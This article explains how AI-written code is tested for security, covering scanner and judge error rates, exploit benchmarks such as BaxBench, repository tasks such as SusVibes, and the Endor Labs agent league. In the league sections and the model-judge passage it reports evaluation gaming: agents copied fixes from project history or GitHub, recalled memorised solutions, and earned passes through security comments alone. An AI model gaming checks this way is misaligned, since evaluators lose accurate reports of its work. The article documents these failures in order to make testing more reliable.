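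Finally, a test can look bigger than it is, because answers to the same task resemble each other, as they did in the 2021 test. Survey statisticians correct for this with a simple formula:

effective number of samples = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of programs, m is the number per task, and r measures how similar answers to the same task are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different tasks) to 1 (all flawed or all safe). Cankurt's 534 samples consist of six answers to each of 89 prompts. Five of the six models produced five or six vulnerable answers each on the prompts about fetching addresses, so r is clearly above zero. If r were 0.5, the 534 samples would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval around 25% would widen from 21–29% to 18–32%.

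The 81 prompts behind the seven-tool comparison probably overlap as well. Pearce and colleagues planned three scenarios for each weakness, or 36 for the 12 weaknesses that Morkonda and colleagues tested, so many of the prompts are likely to be different descriptions of the same scenario. Real data also contains repeats. Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched the chats for passwords and access keys and found only 34 different keys in 84 conversations, because some users had pasted in the same prompt repeatedly. *AI Code in the Wild* reports near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects.

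Collecting more answers per task gives a more precise rate of insecure code for those tasks, but only adding tasks improves the estimate for other tasks. To get a confidence interval that accounts for differences between tasks, a tester can repeatedly draw tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each, and recalculate the rate each time. The spread of those rates gives the interval.

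## Deciding which answers are insecure

How a tester decides which answers are insecure can change the vulnerable rate as much as the choice of tasks. Cankurt, for example, rejected most of the findings his scanners reported, so his rate would have been higher if he had accepted them.

There are four common ways to decide.

| Method | How it works | Main cost | What it tends to miss | What it tends to invent |
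|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | A scanner compares the source code with rules for known bad patterns | Almost nothing per program | Flaws without a fixed pattern, such as a missing permission check | Flaws in code that is harmless in its context |
| Exploit tests | A test program runs the code and attacks it | Hours of expert work to write the attacks for each task | Any flaw for which nobody wrote an attack | Little, apart from doubtful attacks on memory or processor use |
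| Model judge | A language model reads the code and gives a verdict | A model call or more per program | Failures that show up only when the code runs | Flaws in features the code doesn't have |
| Human review | An expert reads the code | Expert time for every program | Depends on how strict the reviewer is | Depends on how strict the reviewer is |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well any of these methods works. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of insecure programs that the method flags. Specificity is the share of secure programs that it passes. Both matter, since a scanner that flags every program has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Papers also often report precision, the share of flagged programs that are insecure.

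### Scanners

Static analysis is still the usual way to judge whether code is insecure. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) lists nine studies of AI-written code that leading software engineering venues published in 2025. Eight used scanners to judge the code.

Simple scanners such as Bandit and Semgrep look for bad patterns in the structure of the code, for instance a call to a function that runs whatever text it receives. CodeQL can also trace data through a program, so in the web-shop example it can follow the user's text from the search box into the SQL command.

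This tracing causes false alarms, because scanners often assume that data can take any path through the program. *ZeroFalse* (2025) describes a program that puts the user's text in a list and then builds an SQL query from a different, harmless item in the same list. CodeQL reports an SQL injection because the text goes into the list and something from the list goes into the query. Scanners also raise false alarms when they ignore what the program is for. Semgrep has a rule against servers that listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which lets other machines connect. The rule helps a programmer who has exposed a test server by accident, but many servers are supposed to accept such connections.

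Scanners also miss flaws. In an example from Firouzi and Ghafari, the scanners reported nothing wrong with a function that should redirect visitors only to pages on example.com. An address like `https://example.com@evil.com` may get past the function's check, and a browser would treat the part before the @ as a user name and go to evil.com.

To measure how often code scanners make such errors, Firouzi and Ghafari had reviewers label 1,080 Python programs by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. The reviewers checked each program only for the weakness its task targeted, and found it in 39% of the programs. CodeQL flagged 34% of the programs the reviewers labeled insecure, and 67% of the programs it flagged had that label. Semgrep flagged 54% of the insecure programs, and 52% of the programs it flagged were labeled insecure.

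The paper doesn't give specificity, but it can be calculated from these figures. Out of 1,000 such programs, 390 would be vulnerable, and CodeQL would flag 133 of them. If 67% of its flags are right, it would flag 198 programs in total, including 65 secure ones. It would pass the other 545 of the 610 secure programs, which gives a specificity of 89%. The same calculation for Semgrep gives 68%. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) reports similar figures for CodeQL on a set of software projects, with 62.5% precision and 28.4% sensitivity.

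A scanner's error rates on one set of tasks are a poor guide to its error rates on another. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on code that the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote for three sets of Python tasks. For each program that worked, they compared the scanners' flags with a separate verdict on its security. The specificities below are again calculated from the published figures.

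| Scanner | Programs | Separate verdict | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | GPT-4o, 108 tasks | Human review | 34% | 89% | 0.23 |
| Semgrep | GPT-4o, 108 tasks | Human review | 54% | 68% | 0.22 |
| Semgrep and Bandit | DeepSeek, BaxBench | Exploit tests | 32% | 64% | −0.03 |
| Semgrep and Bandit | DeepSeek, SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 4% | 98% | 0.02 |
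| Semgrep and Bandit | DeepSeek, RiskyPy | Model judge | 94% | 14% | 0.08 |

The last column measures how well a scanner separates insecure programs from secure ones. It is 1 for a perfect scanner and 0 for one that flags both equally often. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern that a rule could match. RiskyPy includes only tasks on which a scanner flagged a trial solution, so the scanners flag about 90% of its programs, secure or not. On BaxBench, 38.6% of the flagged programs were open to attack, compared with 41.0% of all working programs, so a flag was no evidence of a flaw. Some flagged programs that withstood the attacks may have real flaws that the attacks don't cover, in which case the true specificity is higher than measured.

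### Human reviewers and model judges

An alternative to these unreliable scanners is to have people read the code, but how well reviewers agree depends heavily on the question. For the 1,080 GPT-4o programs, a second reviewer checked one program per task, and the two reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether it had the targeted weakness (Cohen's kappa was 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

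Lunghi and colleagues had two engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, read 50 programs and decide whether each had any vulnerability that somebody could exploit in the context of the task. They agreed on only 33 programs, with a kappa of 0.36. The first engineer called 20 programs insecure and the second called 33 insecure, so the vulnerable rate is 40% or 66%, depending on the reviewer. In 15 of the 17 disagreements, only the second engineer called the program insecure, so they differed mostly in how strict they were. A written rule about which attackers and which weaknesses count would probably settle many of these cases.

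A model judge can apply the same broad question to thousands of programs. Lunghi and colleagues gave their reviewers' definition to GPT-5.1, which agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, more often than the engineers agreed with each other. On the 33 programs where the engineers agreed, the judge gave the same answer for 28. That is decent, but these were the easier cases and it still got five wrong.

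Language models used as judges often report flaws that don't exist. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) compared them with three scanners on the same code. The scanners missed flaws in 12 to 19 of 44 samples. The model judges gave much lower security scores than the scanners did, partly because of false alarms. One judge reported a logging flaw in a program that logged nothing. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, DeepSeek V3 had the highest ratio of false alarms to reported flaws, while the scanners CodeQL and SonarQube had the lowest.

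A model judge can be too lenient as well. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) examined the verdicts in DualGauge, a set of tasks where GPT-4o judges the results of security tests. In two tasks the program never ran, but the judge read the code and passed it on every security test. In another, a program that should have rejected a huge input kept running until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds, and the judge passed it too. In 2 of 371 verdicts, the judge justified a pass by citing a security requirement that the coding model had named in a comment. Comments don't protect a program, so a model that writes reassuring ones could score better than its code deserves. The security company CrowdStrike also relied on a model judge when it looked for signs of deliberate weaknesses.

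### BaxBench and exploit tests

An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. The best-known set of such tests is *BaxBench* (2025), in which a model writes the server-side code (the backend) for web applications. The model has to implement 28 scenarios, such as a login service or a file search, in each of 14 web frameworks across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks.

For each task, the model gets a description of the application and a formal list of the requests it must answer. The test system starts the finished application in an isolated container. Functional tests first send ordinary requests and check the replies. In the login scenario, for instance, they register two users and log them in. Exploits then send hostile requests through the same interface, such as a request for a file outside the folder the application is supposed to serve, or an SQL injection. To see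 whether an attack worked, the tests can also check the application's files, database, and memory and processor use.

Security experts wrote the tests by hand. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) estimates the work at about three hours per scenario. But the tests interact with the application only from outside, so one set works for all 14 frameworks. A scanner, by contrast, needs rules for each language, and its results depend on how good those rules are.

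When the benchmark came out, no model wrote programs that passed the functional tests and resisted every attack more than 35% of the time. The exploits broke about half of the programs that passed the functional tests. Results have since improved.

| Model | Tasks | Working | Correct and secure | Working programs with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model when BaxBench came out | All 392 | – | 35% | About half, across models |
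| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | All 392, without resource-exhaustion attacks | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in the coding agent Claude Code | 56 (28 scenarios in two Python frameworks) | 84% | 61% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 84 single-file Python tasks | 66% | 39% | 41% |

The second row comes from von Arx and colleagues, the third from Farinha and the last from Lunghi and colleagues. Farinha also cites a published score of 56.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark's ordinary prompt, which doesn't mention security. A prompt that names the weaknesses raises the score. The rows use different subsets and attacks, so they don't rank the models reliably. Still, programs by the two Claude models withstood attacks much more often than those by the models tested when the benchmark came out.

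The scores also depend on the size of the applications. Von Arx and colleagues used GPT-5 to build 40 new scenarios of the same kind. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced working programs for 83% of these tasks, but only 36% of its programs were both correct and secure. On the ten hardest scenarios, which have five types of request on average, the rate was 25%.

### Why function and security need a joint score

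The two stages matter because a program that does nothing is very hard to attack. Lunghi and colleagues tested ways of feeding scanner reports back to a model so that it can fix its code. One of these, FDSP, reduced the share of BaxBench programs with a successful attack to zero for both Qwen models in the study, but it also left none of the programs working. Without the reports, 33.3% of the larger model's programs were successfully attacked.

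The cause was the rule against listening on 0.0.0.0. BaxBench applications have to listen on that address, because the tests reach them from outside the container. When the scanner flagged the address, the models changed it, so neither the functional tests nor the attacks could connect. In a gentler method, called Steering, the prompt told the models to put the task first if it conflicted with the scanner's advice. They still removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Steering reduced the share of attacked programs from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the correct-and-secure rate also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

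A model judge can also rate broken code as safe. On RiskyPy, a prompt-rewriting technique called PromSec raised the share of the smaller Qwen model's programs that the judge rated safe from 47.9% to 68.5%, but only 1.4% of those programs worked.

Newer test sets run functional and security tests on the same program. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as the probability that one program meets both its functional and its security requirements. This probability can't be calculated from separate pass rates. If 60% of programs work and 60% resist attack, anywhere from 20% to 60% could do both.

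Two assistants can also have the same joint rate when the working code from one is much more often vulnerable. Suppose one assistant's programs work 80% of the time and half of the working ones are vulnerable, while another's work 50% of the time and a fifth of the working ones are vulnerable. Both have a correct-and-secure rate of 40%, but a programmer who keeps only code that works would be much safer with the second. A tester should therefore also report the share of working programs that were successfully attacked.

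Secure code can also fail functional tests. Farinha gave models a list of security requirements with each task, and some of the resulting applications failed because their checks were too strict for the test data. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test's password was "pass1". Another would not start with the 11-character secret key that BaxBench supplies. The joint score counts such failures against the model even when unrealistic test data caused them.

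### What a failed exploit proves

A successful exploit is strong evidence that code is insecure because it demonstrates the harm. Von Arx and colleagues checked all 71 exploits that their system wrote for the BaxBench scenarios and found one unsound. They had more doubts about attacks that exhaust a server's resources, both their own and BaxBench's, because these often depended on how much traffic the application should handle, which the task never specified. They excluded resource exhaustion from their main results.

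A failed exploit shows only that this attack, in this form, didn't work on this program. Each BaxBench scenario has one to four security tests, and the whole benchmark covers 13 types of weakness, so an application could be seriously vulnerable to an attack that wasn't tested and still count as secure.

Von Arx and colleagues ran a second set of exploits on the same programs and marked more than twice as many insecure as the original set had. The new exploits tried more variants of the same attack in some scenarios and looked for another weakness in others. For example, they tested for command injection where the original exploits tested only whether an attacker could read files outside the permitted folder. But among 2,227 working programs, the second set missed 164 that the original had caught, mostly because it didn't check whether the application stored passwords in plain text. Any correct-and-secure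 rate from exploit tests is therefore an upper limit, apart from errors in the tests.

An attack can also fail because it was never carried out. One of Farinha's login applications rejected any request with a field that the specification didn't mention. The security test's login request contained such a field, so the application rejected it and the test ended without a result. In his runs with ordinary prompts, five or six of the 28 applications had at least one unfinished security test. An unfinished test doesn't show whether the attack would have worked, so these cases need their own column instead of being counted as secure or insecure.

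### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often a judge makes mistakes, simple algebra can remove the average effect of the mistakes from the vulnerable rate. The judge flags insecure programs at a rate equal to its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags secure programs, at a rate of 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups gives

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

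Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges.

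Raw rates can be misleading because even an assistant that never writes insecure code would have an observed rate of 1 − specificity, the share of secure programs that the judge wrongly flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this bias with a judge whose error rates are 30% and 10%. If a security judge flagged 30% of secure programs and missed 10% of insecure ones, an assistant with a true rate of 10% would have an observed rate of 36%.

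As an example with measured errors, suppose CodeQL flags 100 of 500 new answers, or 20%, and that its error rates are the ones from the GPT-4o programs, a sensitivity of 34% and a specificity of 89%. Then

true rate = (0.20 + 0.89 − 1) / (0.34 + 0.89 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.23 = 39%

So the estimated true rate is about twice the scanner's, but dividing by 0.23 also multiplies any error in the scanner's rate by more than four. If CodeQL had flagged 15% of the answers, the estimate would be 17%, and if it had flagged 25%, the estimate would be 61%. With 500 answers, chance alone can move the observed 20% by about 3.5 points either way, which becomes about 15 points in the corrected rate. The estimate also depends on the specificity, and would be 26% if the specificity were 85% and 48% if it were 93%.

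*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the general rule that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the denominator, so halving the denominator makes the variance four times as large. The formula breaks down when the denominator is zero. With the scanners' error rates on DeepSeek's BaxBench programs, the denominator is −0.03. If the scanners flagged 40% of a new batch, the corrected rate would be about −130%, which is impossible. The correction fails here because the scanners' flags contain too little information about which programs are insecure.

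The error rates must also come from the same kind of tasks, because the scanners' sensitivity ranged from 4% to 94% in the table above even though the same model had written the code. A tester therefore needs to check some of the new answers by hand, and can get a steadier estimate by using the scanner to choose which ones. In the example, the tester could read all 100 flagged answers and a random 100 of the 400 unflagged ones. If 67 of the flagged and 32 of the unflagged answers turn out to be vulnerable, the total for the batch is 67 + 4 × 32 = 195 out of 500, or 39% again. The margin is now about 8 points either way instead of 15, for 200 answers read. This method gives a sensible estimate even if the scanner is useless, because the estimate relies on the hand-checked answers.

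### Using disagreement to find a bad measure

Most testers won't know their judge's error rates at the start. Running a second method on the same programs is a cheap way to find out whether there is a problem, as long as they compare the verdicts program by program. Semgrep passed 60% of the 1,080 GPT-4o programs and the human reviewers passed 61%, which looks like excellent agreement. In fact, Semgrep missed roughly 190 vulnerable programs and raised false alarms on about 210 secure ones, and the errors nearly cancelled out. Firouzi and Ghafari report that 65% of its verdicts matched the reviewers'. (The sensitivity and precision they give imply 63%, and 68% for CodeQL instead of the 61% they state.)

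Another warning sign is a method that gives every model nearly the same score. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, CodeQL rated every model's code nearly 100% secure, while Bandit and another scanner, Bearer, gave lower scores. A reader who saw only the CodeQL results might have concluded that the models almost never write insecure code.

Different ways of judging security are especially likely to disagree when the same scanner both guides the model and judges the result. Lunghi and colleagues compared ordinary code with code written with scanner feedback 12 times on RiskyPy. The feedback significantly raised the share of programs that worked and triggered no scanner alerts in all 12 comparisons. When a separate model judged the code, the share of programs that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two. Kadam retested many published techniques side by side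 and found that security techniques reduced the number of flagged flaws far more often than they raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

Comparing the two methods is useful even if neither is right, because the disagreements show the tester which programs to read. When von Arx and colleagues compared their functional tests with the original BaxBench ones, the two sets agreed on 80.9% of the programs. Agreement was unusually low in four scenarios. When they read through those scenarios, they found two faulty tests in the original benchmark and two ambiguous task descriptions.

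## Testing whole applications and their configuration

Most of the programs discussed so far are short enough to fit in a single answer. Coding agents write much larger ones, and tests of a single function can't find some of the worst flaws in a large program, because those flaws come from how its parts work together.

### Flaws between the parts of a program

Home Assistant, an open-source program that controls lights, locks and other devices in a house, once had such a flaw. Its web interface offered an error log, which could contain sensitive data. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, shows the line responsible, which appears here beside a simplified fix:

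```
# Vulnerable: the web server hands out the file without checking for a login
hass.http.register_static_path(URL_API_ERROR_LOG, log_path, False)

# Fixed: the request goes through a view, and views require a login
hass.http.register_view(APIErrorLogView(log_path))
```

The vulnerable line is a normal way to publish a file. It is dangerous only because Home Assistant's code for static files, elsewhere in the program, skips the login check. Neither a person nor a model can tell this from the surrounding function alone. Compagna gave the task to many combinations of coding agent and model, and only Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced a working and secure solution. The model read the login code and the static-file code before changing anything.

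Doing two steps in the wrong order can also create a flaw. The Python library html-sanitizer, which removes dangerous tags from web pages, used to remove the tags before converting unusual characters into standard ones. An attacker could therefore write a script tag in full-width characters, the wide forms found in East Asian text. The first step treated the tag as harmless text, and the second converted it into a working script tag.

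Khan (2026), in *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, tested the security of server code that GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote for five kinds of web service, such as logins, file uploads and payments. Scanners mostly found configuration problems. In manual attacks, Khan also found steps in an unsafe order and mass assignment, where a service copies every field of a request into its database, so that users can change fields they shouldn't control. DeepSeek's code usually built without errors but was the most vulnerable, and some of it let users open other people's records. Gemini had the most trouble with syntax and wrote safer code that did less. This master's thesis covers only three models and five tasks, so its ranking of the models is weak evidence, but it does show that scanners and manual testing can find different kinds of flaw in the same program.

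### Building a test from a real vulnerability

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, created SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. The name refers to vibe coding, in which people describe the program they want and barely read the code an agent writes. Each task starts from a vulnerability that somebody has already fixed:

1. The researchers find a change that fixed a known vulnerability and also added tests for it.
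2. They go back to the version of the project just before the fix.
3. An agent deletes the code of the feature that contained the flaw.
4. Another agent writes a request for that feature. The request describes what the feature should do and doesn't mention the vulnerability.
5. The coding agent under test gets the project and the request, and can read files, run commands and revise its work.
6. The researchers run the project's functional tests on the result, and then the security tests that came with the original fix. The agent never sees the security tests.

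A task counts only if its functional and security tests give the expected results on three versions of the project. The version without the feature must fail both sets of tests, the old vulnerable version must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version must pass both. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines. Each task has an average of about 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests.

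One task, taken from Django, a widely used Python web framework, is to write a function that checks a password. When an account has no usable password, the safe version runs a fake check so that the response takes about as long as usual. Claude 4 Sonnet's version passed every functional test but returned immediately for these accounts, so an attacker who times the responses can find out which usernames exist.

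Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses, the software that gives a model access to files and commands. Claude 4 Sonnet in the harness SWE-agent solved the most tasks, 57.0%, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both correct and secure, so about 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Across all 12 combinations, the correct-and-secure rate ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%, even though the prompt included a general reminder to consider security. When the researchers also told the agent which kind of weakness the task involved, the rate rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more tasks out of 186, but the agent produced slightly fewer working solutions.

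As in the 2021 Copilot test, every task is one where a mistake is easy to make, so these rates don't apply to everything an agent writes. By design, the original human code fails the security tests on every task.

The safest model is also hard to identify because each model solves different tasks. A model that solves only the easy ones might look secure just because easy tasks have simpler security problems. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the models only on tasks that all of them solved. On those, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks in any one harness, so the comparison covers very few tasks.

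### Going back to the original mistake

The version just before a fix may be much newer than the one in which a developer made the mistake. For *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore went back to the change that introduced each flaw. They started with 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, each with a small program that triggers the flaw. They ran that program on earlier versions to find the change after which it first triggered the flaw. After this and further checks, 105 tasks from 41 projects remained, nearly all about memory safety.

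To count as correct, a solution must behave the same as the human one on the project's functional tests, an average of 434 per task. The researchers then run the program that triggers the original flaw, and scan the new code with Semgrep for flaws that weren't in the project before. They classify each solution as incorrect, correct but vulnerable, correct but suspicious (the scanner found something new), or correct and secure.

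The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, wrote correct code for 46.7% of the tasks and correct and secure code for 23.8%. The average over all 15 combinations of model and harness was 11.6%. Chen, Huang and colleagues read 120 of the programs flagged as "suspicious" and found that about half were false alarms, 39% were dangerous only under certain conditions, and 11% were clearly vulnerable. Giving these programs their own category was sensible, since counting them all as vulnerable would have overstated the problem and ignoring them would have missed some real flaws.

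### Whether more code means more flaws

SusVibes and SecureVibeBench both use large projects, so their low scores could be due to the amount of code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests this with three tasks for each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. The agent fills in missing functions in the first task (155 lines on average), rewrites whole files in the second (1,782 lines), and rewrites a large part of the project in the third (4,120 lines). Hidden tests check whether each result works and is secure.

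Six models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, and correct and secure code for 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 was the best. Larger tasks made the agents less likely to finish with working code but didn't make the code less secure. So a function-sized task can expose flaws in how parts of a program work together, if the agent can see the rest of the project and the security test attacks the whole running program.

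No model avoided the same vulnerability at all three task sizes in more than 12% of cases. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so chance accounts for some of the inconsistency, but an agent that avoids a flaw in a small task may still introduce it in a large one.

Wu and colleagues made the set hard by favoring vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. Some of them work for the team behind Qwen, and a Qwen model helped write the tests. It was also one of the six models tested, and ranked in the middle. The researchers found that many of the existing security tests for these vulnerabilities only searched the source code, so a program could sometimes pass if the agent added the right comments. They rewrote the tests and, for each task, checked that the vulnerable code still failed when the fix was pasted in as comments.

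### The Endor Labs league

Endor Labs, which sells security tools, runs a public ranking of coding agents called the Agent Security League. The company gains if agents look insecure, because the ranking's page also advertises an Endor product as "the security harness your coding agent is missing". But the tasks and most of the testing software come from SusVibes, which university researchers built, so others can check the results.

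The league uses the original version of SusVibes, which had 200 tasks, but scores only 179 of them because the other 21 have security tests that are too strict (Compagna, 2026, *Agent Security League*). One of these tests, from the web-template library Jinja, requires an error message with the exact words "Spaces are not allowed". An agent wrote a stricter check that blocked the attack, but it failed the test because its error message was different.

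Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed 21 combinations of model and harness tested up to the end of May 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in the Cursor harness, tied for the highest share of working solutions, at 84.9%. GPT-5.5 in Cursor also had the highest share of solutions that were both correct and secure, at 24.0%. Newer models have since passed both figures. In September, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported that 87.2% of solutions from Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code worked and 37.4% were both correct and secure.

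| Test | Model and harness | Working | Correct and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 186 tasks | Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SusVibes, 186 tasks | Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% |
| SecureVibeBench, 105 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent | 46.7% | 23.8% | 51% |
| Endor league, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
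| Endor league, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Endor league, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure. The functional tests don't show which ones are secure, so a person has to read all 156. Haynes estimates that the review would cost about $7,800, at half an hour per solution and $100 an hour, compared with $672 for the model itself.

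Kadam independently ran current models on SusVibes and found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of tasks. In the league, that share is 50% for Fable 5.1, 48% for GPT-6 Astra, and about 41% for the slightly older Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Endor's figures therefore look roughly right, although it has an interest in the outcome.

### Copied and remembered fixes

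The league's early results were badly inflated because SusVibes projects came with their full history, including the fix that the agent was supposed to work out. Compagna confirmed that SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 had copied the fix in 163 of the 200 tasks. Its correct-and-secure rate was 64% with these solutions and 1.5% without them. After Endor hid the history, some agents downloaded the fixed files from GitHub instead. Endor now forbids such shortcuts in the prompt, scans the agents' logs for them, has a language model review suspicious cases, and counts confirmed ones as failures.

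Restricting file and internet access can't stop a model from recalling a fix it saw in training, as models probably did with the HumanEval+ problems. Opus 5's correct-and-secure rate was 46.4% with remembered solutions included and 32.4% with them excluded. Fable 5.1's rate was 41.3% with them and 37.4% without, so excluding remembered solutions reversed the order of the two models. Deciding whether a solution was remembered takes judgement, and some of these classifications are probably wrong.

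Endor has also changed its scoring, so scores from different editions of the league are not comparable. The same March run of GPT-5.4 in Codex had a correct-and-secure rate of 17.3% in the April report and 21.8% in the later table. Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning* attributes such changes to errors in the old scoring and to shortcuts that the company had not detected earlier.

The harness also affects the score. In Compagna's *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026), the same model had a correct-and-secure rate of 29% in Cursor and 19.0% in Claude Code. Compagna suggests allowing 2 to 3 points either way for variation between repeated runs, and the gap between the two harnesses is well outside that margin. A security score therefore describes a model together with its harness and settings, and an organisation that uses the model in another harness needs its own test.

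Only three of the league's tasks are about security misconfiguration, and as of the April report no combination had solved any of them securely.

### Theori's test of 28 applications

A July 2026 study by Theori, another security company, examined whole applications that agents had built using five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that the agents built 28 applications, some from a specification, some from a casual prompt, and some by rewriting an old PHP program. Theori examined them with Xint, a testing platform it sells. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* describes the PHP rewrites as a hardened version of a mature production program, so the agents may not have built these entirely from scratch.

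The scans produced 8,827 raw detections. Theori merged duplicates and then wrote working attacks to confirm the rest, which reduced the total to 434 flaws, or about 16 per application. Many of the 95% of detections removed were repeats of the same flaw, not false alarms.

SQL injection and cross-site scripting were rare because the models used parameterised queries and cleaned their inputs without being told to. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, says that models understand well-documented flaws better, and that these flaws are simpler and need less context. In the league, injection was the largest category, with 70 tasks, and on average only 5.9% of the solutions were correct and secure. Both results can be true because the league's tasks come from mature projects where a developer had already made a mistake, often a subtle one like the character conversion in html-sanitizer,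 while an agent that starts a new application can use a standard library that prevents the textbook version. A tester who tries only textbook injection will probably find very little of it in new models' code.

The most common flaw, at 21% of findings, was resource exhaustion, in which an attacker overloads an application or runs up its owner's bill. Typical causes were lists of unlimited length, missing rate limits, and slow tasks that block the whole program. Wesie explains that to avoid these flaws, a model has to know how many requests the service should handle, which the code often doesn't specify. Von Arx and colleagues left such attacks out of their main results for the same reason. Theori must have made its own assumptions about acceptable load, so another tester might count more or fewer of these flaws.

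Access-control flaws, which let users reach data they have no permission to see, made up 11% of findings in the small applications and 28% in the large rewrite. The usual cause is a missing check at one of the application's endpoints, the addresses where it accepts requests. Larger applications have more endpoints, so these flaws can accumulate even if the agent is no more likely to forget each check. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of forgetting the check at each endpoint, an application with 20 endpoints has an 18% chance of missing at least one. With 300 endpoints, the chance is 95%, and three checks are missing on average.

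That could explain the increase, but Theori's numbers can't confirm it because they are shares of all findings. Access control's share would also rise if other flaws became rarer. The rewrite also differed from the small applications in more than size, since it began from an old PHP program. The 28 applications were split among five models, and five or six per model is too few to rank the models.

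### Default keys, open files and missing limits

Many of these flaws are insecure settings. Close to half of the critical findings in Theori's study were exposed secrets, including keys written into the code and default values for a setting called `SECRET_KEY`. Many web frameworks use this key to sign the cookie that shows who is logged in. If an application keeps the default key from a tutorial, anyone who has read the tutorial can sign a cookie that identifies them as the administrator. The application works as well with a default key as with a random one, so a default key doesn't make functional tests fail. Neither does Flask's debug mode, which accounted for many of the findings in the seven-tool comparison.

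File permissions are a similar case. Plate (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex*, describes a tool for satellite images that saved the user's credentials in a file that other accounts on the same computer could read. The fix is to create the file with mode `0o600`, which lets only the owner read and write it. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed an argument to a file function that doesn't accept it, and the program crashed. Every other combination in the league wrote working code for this task. The crash counts as a functional failure, although the mistake was in code meant to open the file safely.

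Unlike an exposed key or a wrong permission, a missing rate limit leaves no faulty line of code for a scanner to match. A tester has to check for the limit directly, for example by sending a thousand login attempts in a minute and seeing whether the application still processes them.

### Cloud, container and Kubernetes files

Organisations increasingly describe their servers, networks and storage in text files, from which a tool such as Terraform creates them. This is called infrastructure as code. Kubernetes, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers, reads similar files called manifests, and Ansible sets up machines from similar files. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that an insecure setting in a cloud template needs no particular input to take effect, because the tool creates the storage or network exactly as written.

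In Terraform, a rule for who may connect to a server over SSH, the usual way to log in remotely, could look like this:

```
# Vulnerable: the whole internet can reach the login port
ingress {
  from_port   = 22
  to_port     = 22
  protocol    = "tcp"
  cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
}

# Fixed: only the company's own network can reach it
ingress {
  from_port   = 22
  to_port     = 22
  protocol    = "tcp"
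  cidr_blocks = ["203.0.113.0/24"]
}
```

The two versions differ only in the range of addresses on the last line. A programmer at the company can log in with either, but the open version also works from home, so it is easier to suggest to someone who can't connect.

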